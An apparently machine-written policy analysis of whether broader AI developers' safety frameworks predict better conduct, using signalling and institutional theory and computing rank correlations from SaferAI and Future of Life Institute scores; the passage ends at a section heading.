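# Does a broader published safety framework predict better conduct by AI developers?

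## What safety frameworks are, and what it means for one to be broad

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Severe risks are those that could cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its operators can no longer direct or shut down. Examples of these frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Some frameworks cover two kinds of risk and others five. Whether a longer list indicates a more careful company depends on what the documents contain, what counts as "longer", and how an outsider could tell that a company is careful.

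### What a framework contains

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a framework into four parts: identifying risks, analysing them against thresholds, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks, and borrowed the scheme from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

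OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how the parts connect. OpenAI lists biological and chemical harm as a risk domain, a class of harm it tracks. For each domain it writes a threat model, which describes how a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm, and derives two thresholds from it. A model reaches "High" if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

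Not every framework has all of these elements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven include a promise to draw out a model's full ability during testing, without which a dangerous model can look harmless.

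### How the documents spread

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19 of that year, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By March 2025 there were twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In December 2025 there were still twelve, and several signatories had published nothing.

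Laws on frameworks came after developers had already begun publishing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines for breaking it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires a framework from the companies that sign it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the American state bills that passed were the modest ones that matched what industry already did.

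As a result, some companies now keep two documents. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the one that meets legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI has made a similar split. The documents also change quickly, so any measurement of a framework needs a date and a version number. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

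Revision can change a framework's structure as well as its wording. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a roadmap of safety goals, periodic risk reports and outside review of those reports, as well as an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Counting only the risk domains a framework covers would miss all of these sections.

Frameworks differ from two other kinds of document that companies cite. A list of AI principles names values such as fairness, privacy or transparency, and a test result usually can't show that a particular model has violated one. A pledge to a government is a promise about future behaviour, which may include a promise to write a framework. Some companies have made pledges without publishing a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but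 has published no framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed a set of commitments from a Chinese state research institute, also without publishing their own frameworks. The Index comes from an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology and has a panel of experts grade the leading AI companies twice a year.

Some frameworks are borderline cases. Cohere's, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are closer to ordinary product safety concerns than to catastrophic risks.

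### Breadth, specificity and binding features

Breadth is the number of risk areas, principles or topics that a document covers. Specificity is how exactly a commitment states what the company will do, when, and on what evidence. A binding feature is any part of the document that makes breaking it costly or difficult. People run the three together all the time, so here is one invented clause written three ways. A company that cared mostly about breadth might write:

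> We assess our models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research, and we apply safeguards as appropriate.

That is seven risk areas, and almost nothing that anyone could later catch the company breaking. A specific version might give up six of the seven:

> Before each release, forty biology students will attempt a planning task, half with the model and half with a search engine. If the model group scores more than 20 percent higher, we will not release the model until our filters block 99 percent of the requests in a fixed test set.

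An outsider with access to the results could now tell whether the company kept its word. But the company still runs the trial, marks it, and can rewrite the clause on the morning of a launch. A binding version would keep that text and add:

> An outside laboratory will run the trial and publish the result. The chief risk officer must sign each release, and any change to this clause takes effect after thirty days. If we release without the signature, customers may cancel and recover a year's fees.

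Each property can vary independently of the others. For example, a law can penalize a company for violating a vague clause, though it is hard to see how a court would decide that the company had failed to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most frameworks, including in passages about decisions as large as pausing development. They also note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation under the California law.

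Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) became broader without being specific about the risks it added. The February 2026 revision, which Microsoft made after new rules in Europe, California and New York, added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the tracked capabilities, bringing the total from three to five. An appendix defines four risk levels for each of the original three. A model counts as High on autonomy, for example, if it can complete a range of tasks equivalent to several days of human work. For the two additions, Microsoft defines no levels and states only that it is researching how to evaluate them and what risk to accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, has the same gap for manipulation. It names four risk domains but sets tiers for only three, and describes the approach to manipulation as exploratory.

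### What breadth looks like in practice

Most frameworks cover similar risks. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains. They suggested four domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI systems that automate AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four.

The table covers six companies over time. The 2025 columns come from the March and December editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 2026 column is based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June and on the Microsoft and OpenAI documents.

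| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; AI research | CBRN; AI research; cyber | Voluntary policy: CBRN; sabotage; AI research. Compliance framework: CBRN; cyber; manipulation; sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI | CBRN; cyber; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Preparedness Framework: as in December. Compliance framework: CBRN; cyber; manipulation; loss of control |
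| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; AI research; deceptive alignment | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | As in December |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; autonomy | As in March | CBRN; cyber; autonomy; manipulation; loss of control |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | As in March | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | As in March | As in March |

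Even this simple count requires judgment. xAI has two categories, but "malicious use" covers both CBRN and cyber weapons, so a different scorer could reasonably give it three. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but manipulation has since returned in the compliance document, so OpenAI's breadth in 2026 depends on which document is counted. Scorers also disagree about what "tracked" means. SaferAI credited OpenAI with tracking several subcategories of autonomy risk, including long-range autonomy, while the Future of Life Institute listed long-range autonomy among the topics OpenAI had set aside for further research.

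A framework's breadth also depends on its harm threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's compliance framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two frameworks that list the same domains can therefore cover very different numbers of possible events.

A framework may cover few risks because its developer considered others and decided to leave them out. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its 2025 policy because, after consulting experts, it judged that the capability was not yet well enough understood. Cohere excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it judged the research on them immature. Most companies said nothing about the risks they left out, and one can disagree with both of these decisions but still prefer them to that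 silence.

The European code requires its signatories to always assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the 2026 column, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each have a document that covers those four or close equivalents. Breadth now differs so little among the leading companies that it cannot do much to separate the careful ones from the careless ones, even if it could have in 2024.

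### How to measure conduct

Conduct is what a developer is observed to do. Researchers have roughly four ways to measure it.

The most direct measure of conduct is whether a company kept its promises. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months, so the same delay would no longer count as a lapse. The weakness of this measure is that a company can improve its record by loosening its promises, or have a perfect record by never promising anything specific.

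Who checks a company's compliance also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded both Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on the companies' own survey answers. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, after committing to share evaluation results. Specific promises are easier to check, but the company may still be the one checking them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of having, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026, based on its own comparison.

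A second approach is to count the tests a company ran. The Index's domain for this includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and access for outside testers. Tests are closer to practice than promises are, but a company can test badly, or test well and then release the model regardless of the results. The 2026 Index found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Outsiders also see only the tests that companies disclose, so, as the Future of Life Institute admits, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

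Researchers can also attack the safeguards themselves or run models through standard safety benchmarks. Both methods require much less trust in the company. But the Institute treats benchmark results as a floor, because they leave out harms such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. Benchmarks also can't show how well a company guards its model weights, the files that contain the trained model, against theft.

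The last of the four outcomes is incidents, meaning harms that a company's models caused and how the company responded. The Index added an indicator for these in 2026. Incidents are the outcome people care about most, but they may be the hardest of the four to compare. A company with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a million, and a company that reports them diligently will look worse than one that doesn't. For the catastrophes that frameworks mainly address, a lack of incidents could be due to good safeguards or luck.

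The Index's overall grade does not avoid these difficulties, because one of its six domains grades the frameworks themselves. Comparing frameworks with overall grades would therefore partly compare the documents with themselves.

### Going together, forecasting and causing

"Does breadth predict conduct?" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

"Predict" can mean that broad frameworks and good conduct tend to occur in the same companies. This is usually measured with a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A rank correlation does the same for two orderings of the same companies. The small number of companies seriously limits what either can show. With twelve companies, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, one time in twenty. With the five companies in the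 2026 Index that have frameworks, that threshold is about 0.88.

"Predict" can also mean that breadth forecasts conduct. For that, the framework has to come before the conduct and improve on a forecast based only on the company's past behaviour. Studies of this kind often report a standardised regression coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs, on average, when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors in the model stay the same.

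Or it can mean that breadth causes good conduct, so that adding a risk domain would make a company behave better. The main obstacle to showing this is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the document and the conduct and can create a misleading correlation between them. Company size is the obvious candidate. A large developer can afford lawyers to write a long framework and engineers to run many tests, so the two would go together even if no engineer had read the framework.

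An investor who wants to pick the safer company needs only a reliable forecast, even if some other factor explains both the framework's breadth and the company's conduct. A legislator considering whether to require longer lists of domains needs to know whether breadth causes better conduct. Microsoft provides something close to a natural experiment, because it added two domains after a change in the law. But the same laws also introduced fines and duties to report incidents, so if Microsoft's conduct improved afterwards, it would be hard to say how much the longer list had contributed.

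## Why a longer list of commitments might, or might not, signal good conduct

An investor who reads safety frameworks to find the safer company is using them as signals. The economist Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), worked out when this is justified, using the example of job applicants. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. In the simplest version of the model, which Spence restated in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), the degree teaches nothing useful. Employers can still use it to identify productive people, provided that earning it takes them less money and effort than it takes unproductive people.

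Suppose a productive worker is worth $100,000 more to an employer over a career than other workers are, and a year of study costs productive people $20,000 and everyone else $40,000. If employers pay the extra $100,000 to anyone with four years of study, the degree costs productive people $80,000 and everyone else $160,000. Only productive people enrol, so employers are right to treat the degree as a sign of productivity. If employers require only two years, everyone enrols, because the degree costs even unproductive people only $80,000, and it no longer shows who is productive.

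For a safety framework, let b be the reputational benefit of publishing a clause: the customers, recruits and goodwill among regulators that it brings. The clause separates careful companies from careless ones only if

> cost to a careful company < b < cost to a careless company

A careless company can still break its word after publishing a clause, though. It will do so if complying would cost more than the loss it expects from breaking the promise, which is the chance of getting caught times the resulting damage. The clause therefore costs the company whichever amount is smaller.

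Suppose b, the gain from being seen as careful, is $10 million. A promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" takes a lawyer an afternoon to write, and an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken it, so careful and careless companies both publish it. Now suppose the promise is that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, and that customers will get refunds if the company skips the test. A careful company that already runs similar tests might pay an extra $4 million. A careless one would face $30 million in costs from new filters and delayed launches, or about as much in refunds if it cheated, so only the careful company publishes. But if the outside tests cost even the careful company $12 million, neither would publish, and an investor couldn't tell which was careful.

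Companies are easier to catch breaking a precise promise, but deterrence also depends on the penalty. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. With the invented numbers above, a company certain of one fine would still come out $9 million ahead. Bad press and departing staff also deter companies from breaking promises. Where the fine is most of the deterrent, though, a careless company can afford to make a precise promise and break it.

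### How far one document should move an observer

Some careless companies will publish even a demanding clause, so a broad framework is evidence that a company is careful, but not proof. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that 90 percent of careful companies publish broad frameworks, and so do 80 percent of careless ones, because the clauses require little of them. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 170 publish, and 90 of those are careful. Seeing a broad framework therefore raises the probability that a company is careful only from 0.5 to 90/170, or about 0.53. If enforcement reduced the share of careless companies that publish to 20 percent, 110 companies would publish, and the probability would rise to 90/110, or about 0.82.

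The careful companies behaved the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the careless ones did. An observer therefore can't judge a signal by looking only at companies with good reputations.

When clauses are easy to add, the lack of a broad framework tells us more about a company's conduct than the presence of one. In the first case, only 10 of the 30 companies without a broad framework are careful, so the probability that such a company is careful falls to 0.33.

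Covering more risk areas does little to make up for weak clauses, because a company that will write one weak clause will write ten. If a framework covered ten risk areas, and each were separate evidence as strong as the 90-to-80 ratio, the ten together would raise the probability to 0.76. Since they aren't separate evidence, an observer learns almost nothing from the tenth clause after seeing the first.

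Publishing a long list of commitments can also be harder for some developers for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Spence worried that the market undervalues talented people for whom schooling is expensive, perhaps because of family income. A small, careful developer with no policy staff could be undervalued in the same way.

### Disclosure as good news or as cover

Accounting researchers have two theories about which companies disclose more, and they make opposite predictions. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) describes both as they apply to pollution, where researchers want to know whether companies that report more about the environment also treat it better.

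Voluntary disclosure theory applies signalling to company reports. If a company that pollutes little stays quiet, investors assume its record is average, so it has a reason to publish. A heavy polluter would have to lie to match that report, and lying is risky, so it discloses less or nothing. If the theory is right, companies that disclose more should also perform better. This depends on how risky it is to lie. A regulator can show that an emissions figure is false, but it's much harder to show that a company doesn't "take manipulation risk seriously".

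According to legitimacy theory, companies disclose more in response to social and political pressure. A company with a poor record has more to explain, so it publishes more in the hope of changing what people think of it. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, for instance, other oil companies expanded their environmental disclosures. An AI developer might similarly add risk domains to its framework after repeated bad press.

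Both theories can be right at once. The best companies may publish to stand out and the worst to defend themselves, while the middling ones stay quiet. Disclosure plotted against performance would then form a U-shaped curve, a pattern that Cho and colleagues report two studies found. A simple correlation could then be near zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that disclosure was unrelated to performance.

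The kind of statements a company publishes may indicate its motive better than their number. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found some support for both theories in the same data. According to *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a write-up of that research by Sustainability Reports, companies shamed into disclosing by negative coverage tend to offer "soft" information that is hard to verify. The equivalent in an AI framework would be covering many domains but setting few thresholds.

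### Alike on paper

Signalling and legitimacy theory both assume that someone at the company decides what to publish with an audience in mind. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) put less emphasis on deliberate calculation. They argued that organisations adopt the offices, policies and programmes their society regards as proper, which brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not the new structure works. For example, a university that hires a Nobel laureate may attract grants and brighter students even though it gets less teaching for its money.

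The adopted structure often fits the daily work badly. Enforcing it closely would disrupt the work or document the mismatch, so organisations let their practice differ from the structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with an education, which is harder for a customer to inspect than a car. Preventing a catastrophe is harder to judge than either, because nothing happens when it succeeds.

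They also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices, and to keep inspection to a minimum. AI developers' documents have converged. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI, describes a similar pattern for AI principles, with institutions in many countries endorsing the same values while organisations struggle to turn them into daily practice. But convergence alone doesn't show decoupling, because companies that face the same dangers and the same European code would write similar documents even if they all intended to keep their commitments.

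Regulation might widen the gap. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as regulatory pressure grows, organisations add committees, roles and reports without a proportionate gain in control over what they deploy. This still needs testing, and it concerns symbolic structures in general, of which a long list of risk domains would be only one example.

Decoupling needn't involve deceit. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith on display was "in no way fraudulent", and that people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and found that, under identical pressures, some companies decoupled intentionally and others without a plan. At an AI developer, the safety team might sincerely write a clause that the product team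 never reads.

Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), argue that a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common. A company carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy may not achieve its purpose. For example, a developer could run every biological weapons test it promised, on schedule, using questions that a textbook could answer. It would learn little about whether its model would help a novice build a weapon, yet it would pass an audit of its promises in full. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complex, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Nine versions of Anthropic's policy in about three years look a bit like perpetual reform, though frequent revision is also desirable when the technology changes this fast.

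### What happens when someone counts

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a mathematical model of a company that sells AI systems. To make a sale, the company must meet a minimum level of auditability, which includes visible documentation. It also chooses how much effort to put into reducing harm, and it faces a penalty only when harm occurs and someone has evidence. Customers can look for that evidence, but they look less when changing supplier would be expensive, because they could do little with what they found.

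In the solution, the seller meets the visible minimum exactly. How much the seller reduces harm depends on how exposed it is to enforcement. In the worked example, the chance of harm would be 60 percent if the seller did nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the seller reduces that chance to 37 percent. Lower switching costs bring it to 27 percent, and also adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. These numbers depend on parameters that Burnat and Davidson chose for convenience. The seller's auditability is identical in all three cases, so a buyer who checked only whether the seller met the minimum could not tell which case applied.

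In their model a customer or certifier sets the minimum, but a scorecard can have the same effect. If raters award a point for each risk domain, a company can earn each point by writing a paragraph, while developing a usable threshold might take months and earn nothing. A company that considered a risk and explained why it left it out would get no point for it, but one that mentioned the risk and did nothing about it would.

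Padding of this kind also makes the score less informative. Breadth could have been a decent signal before anyone scored it, when only companies with a real interest in a risk bothered to write about it. As careless companies learn what raters reward, the share of them with broad frameworks might climb from 20 percent to 80 percent. A broad framework would then raise an observer's probability that a company is careful to only 0.53, instead of 0.82.

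### Promises that become expensive to keep

So far the cost of a clause has been fixed, but many of the commitments in frameworks are conditional. For example, a company may promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, it will hold the model back until safeguards are ready. If no model is near that threshold when the framework is published, making the promise costs a careful or careless company almost nothing. The cost comes later, when a model crosses the threshold while rivals are preparing their own releases. Keeping the promise may then cost more than b, even for a company that made it sincerely.

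In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety frameworks, often called responsible scaling policies, once they became inconvenient. As Gallagher recounts their argument, frontier development depends on investors and computing providers who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety must act like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier. Gallagher thinks the prediction has come true, citing among other evidence Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework, which dropped a commitment to pause.

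The reasoning supports a slightly weaker claim than the prediction, which is that a profit-maximising company can be expected to keep a commitment for as long as breaking it would cost more than keeping it. The cost of breaking it depends on customers, staff, courts and what rivals have bound themselves to do. Abandoning a voluntary framework may cost very little, since the company can revise the document and then comply with the new version.

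Competition can also affect capability measurements before a company changes its policy's text. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Even so, the pressure complicates attempts to strengthen easy commitments by attaching greater consequences to them. A company that loses more when its model crosses a threshold has more reason to want a low test result, and it often runs the test itself.

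### The best case for breadth

The strongest argument for a long list is that a company is unlikely to test for a risk it has never named. METR notes that developers use their frameworks to say which evaluations they will run, so a risk left off the list has no threat model and therefore no threshold. Without a threshold, nobody knows which results should cause alarm, and probably nobody is assigned to find out. Even a vague clause gives employees something to cite in a meeting and outsiders something to ask about.

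In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called a clearly articulated policy on catastrophic risks "extremely valuable" and credited it with providing a structured framework. This is the company's opinion of its own policy, and it concerns how clear the policy is as much as how much it covers.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on how companies organise their work, not on a comparison of named and unnamed risks. Researchers sometimes test for unlisted risks out of curiosity, and outside testers bring their own lists. If a company tests only for risks it has named, but doesn't always test for those, then a missing domain is a warning and a listed one, like manipulation in Microsoft's framework, is weak reassurance. The benefit of adding a domain probably shrinks as the list grows. A company that adds loss of control to a list of two may start looking at something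 important, whereas a ninth domain may mostly take testers away from the other eight.

### Telling the theories apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about things that an outsider could, at least in principle, observe.

| Explanation | Broad frameworks should go with | Further evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling and voluntary disclosure | Better conduct, mainly where clauses are costly to fake | Careless companies drop or narrow clauses when enforcement tightens |
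| Legitimacy | Worse conduct | Frameworks grow after incidents or bad press, mostly through soft statements |
| Decoupling of policy from practice | Neither better nor worse conduct | Documents converge while practice varies, and companies avoid inspection |
| Decoupling of means from ends | Kept promises, but no less harm | Companies pass audits, yet their safeguards fail when outsiders attack them |
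| Naming a risk prompts testing | Tests for more kinds of risk | A company starts testing for a risk after adding it to the list |

A positive correlation between breadth and good conduct would not show that one causes the other. Spence showed that a labour market in which education only identifies productive people can have the same pattern of schooling and salaries as one in which education makes people productive. To tell the two apart, an economist would need to see how people from the less productive group perform with a degree they would not normally have got. The equivalent test for frameworks is to see how a careless company behaves once it has to publish a broad one. If the new clauses improve its conduct, breadth itself has some effect, but if its conduct stays the same, broad frameworks only identify companies that were already careful.

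## Watchdog scores: do better frameworks go with better practice

Two nonprofits have already done much of the work of comparing AI developers' safety frameworks with their behaviour. SaferAI scores what companies write in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade both the frameworks and the harms that each company's models cause. These scores can be used to check whether companies with better frameworks also behave better, and whether breadth is what matters.

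### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is that the company states the most risk it will accept in each domain, for example as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, for a framework that never mentions the matter, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each was, and the four parts of a framework count equally towards the total. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked every score for consistency between companies.

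Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard comes from older industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so the low scores partly reflect how new the AI industry is. But a company that copied the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most could do much better with practices already in use.

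These are the scores for eight of the larger developers:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
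| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |

G42, an Emirati company, came third overall with 24 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a potential conflict of interest but doesn't make the score wrong.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scores. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good safety practices but a thin document scores badly, while one that writes detailed promises and ignores them scores well. They also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company can earn points for setting a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit and then picking an auditor who lacks the expertise. Although the scoring rules are detailed, two reasonable people could still disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent.

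SaferAI suggests that better frameworks could make the industry substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Its scores can't test that assumption because they contain no information about conduct. A comparison with other ratings gives a slight reason to doubt it, though. SaferAI scores Meta a point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counted things like safety research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

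### An index that grades documents and harms separately

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its index in July, using evidence up to June 3. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Institute staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts then gave companies letter grades by domain, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. Not every expert graded every domain, so the published grade is the average of the grades from those who did. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

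The Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators that match SaferAI's four parts. The staff also drew on SaferAI's evidence but left the scoring to the panel. Current Harms has nine indicators. Four are groups of safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run on a model without the company's help. The others cover protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, watermarking, privacy, military use, and serious incidents and how the company responded. The Institute describes Current Harms as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", so it is the index's closest equivalent to a grade for conduct.

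The two sets of grades are enough to work out a rank correlation. All the correlations in this section are this report's calculations from the published scores, not figures from either nonprofit.

The first step is to convert the letter grades to numbers on the index's scale, where a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Each company then gets a rank in each domain, and companies with the same grade get the average of their places. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second and third on Current Harms, so both get 2.5. The last step before applying the formula is to square the difference between each company's two ranks.

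| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | 1 | B- (2.7) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | 2 | C (2.0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | 3 | C (2.0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | 4 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| xAI | D (1.0) | 5 | F (0) | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
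| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | 8.5 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral | F (0) | 8.5 | F (0) | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 31. With n companies, the usual formula is:

> rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

For nine companies, that gives 1 − 186/720, or 0.74. The formula is slightly off when ranks are tied. The exact method, an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, gives 0.735, which still rounds to 0.74. All later figures use the exact method.

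Four of the nine companies have no framework, so their framework grades mostly reflect pledges they signed and safety teams they employ. Among the five that have one, the order on frameworks is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. The order on Current Harms is the same except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie, which gives a rank correlation of 0.97.

The pattern is similar in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's grades, from December 2025. The correlation is 0.65 for all eight companies it covered and 0.87 for the same five with frameworks.

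### Which part of a framework goes with the harms grade

A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but the framework grade measures quality much more than breadth. The number of risks a company covers is only one part of one of the four indicators. The reviewers explained their grades by praising Anthropic for its definitions, thresholds and accountability, and criticising xAI for having nobody clearly in charge of decisions.

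SaferAI scores each part separately, and the table compares those scores with the Summer 2026 Current Harms grades of the same five companies. It also shows the number of risk domains listed for each framework in METR's two 2025 comparisons, which is the simplest measure of breadth.

| What is compared with Current Harms | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SaferAI: risk treatment | 0.97 |
| SaferAI: overall score | 0.82 |
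| SaferAI: risk identification | 0.55 |
| SaferAI: risk governance | 0.46 |
| SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | -0.06 |
| Number of risk domains, December 2025 | 0.73 |
| Number of risk domains, March 2025 | 0.30 |

Risk treatment covers the safeguards a company says it will use and how it will check that they work. Scores for risk treatment rank the five companies in the same order as the Institute's framework grades, which is why both correlations are 0.97. A plausible reason is that a company that can describe its filters and monitoring in detail probably has some.

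Of SaferAI's scores, risk identification comes closest to measuring breadth, and its correlation is much weaker. Even this score depends on more than breadth. Meta tracked only two risk domains but scored 23 percent, one point more than Google DeepMind, which had a much longer list of domains, because Meta described concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe. Microsoft tracked three domains, as many as Anthropic did in December 2025, but scored 7 percent to Anthropic's 26 percent.

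Frameworks that score higher on identifying risks don't always score higher on treating them. Across all twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.43. xAI got 22 percent for identifying risks and 5 percent for treating them, while Microsoft got 7 and 28.

The exact order of the rows means little, because the correlations can shift a lot with small changes in the scores, the companies included or the way domains are counted. The correlation for risk identification would have been 0.82 instead of 0.55 if Google DeepMind had scored 24 percent instead of 22. Leaving Google DeepMind out would raise the correlation for governance from 0.46 to 0.80. Counting xAI's "malicious use" category as two domains instead of one would lower the December 2025 correlation for the number of domains from 0.73 to 0.34.

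Also, SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while the 2026 panel had a much-revised successor to assess.

### Reasons to doubt the 0.97

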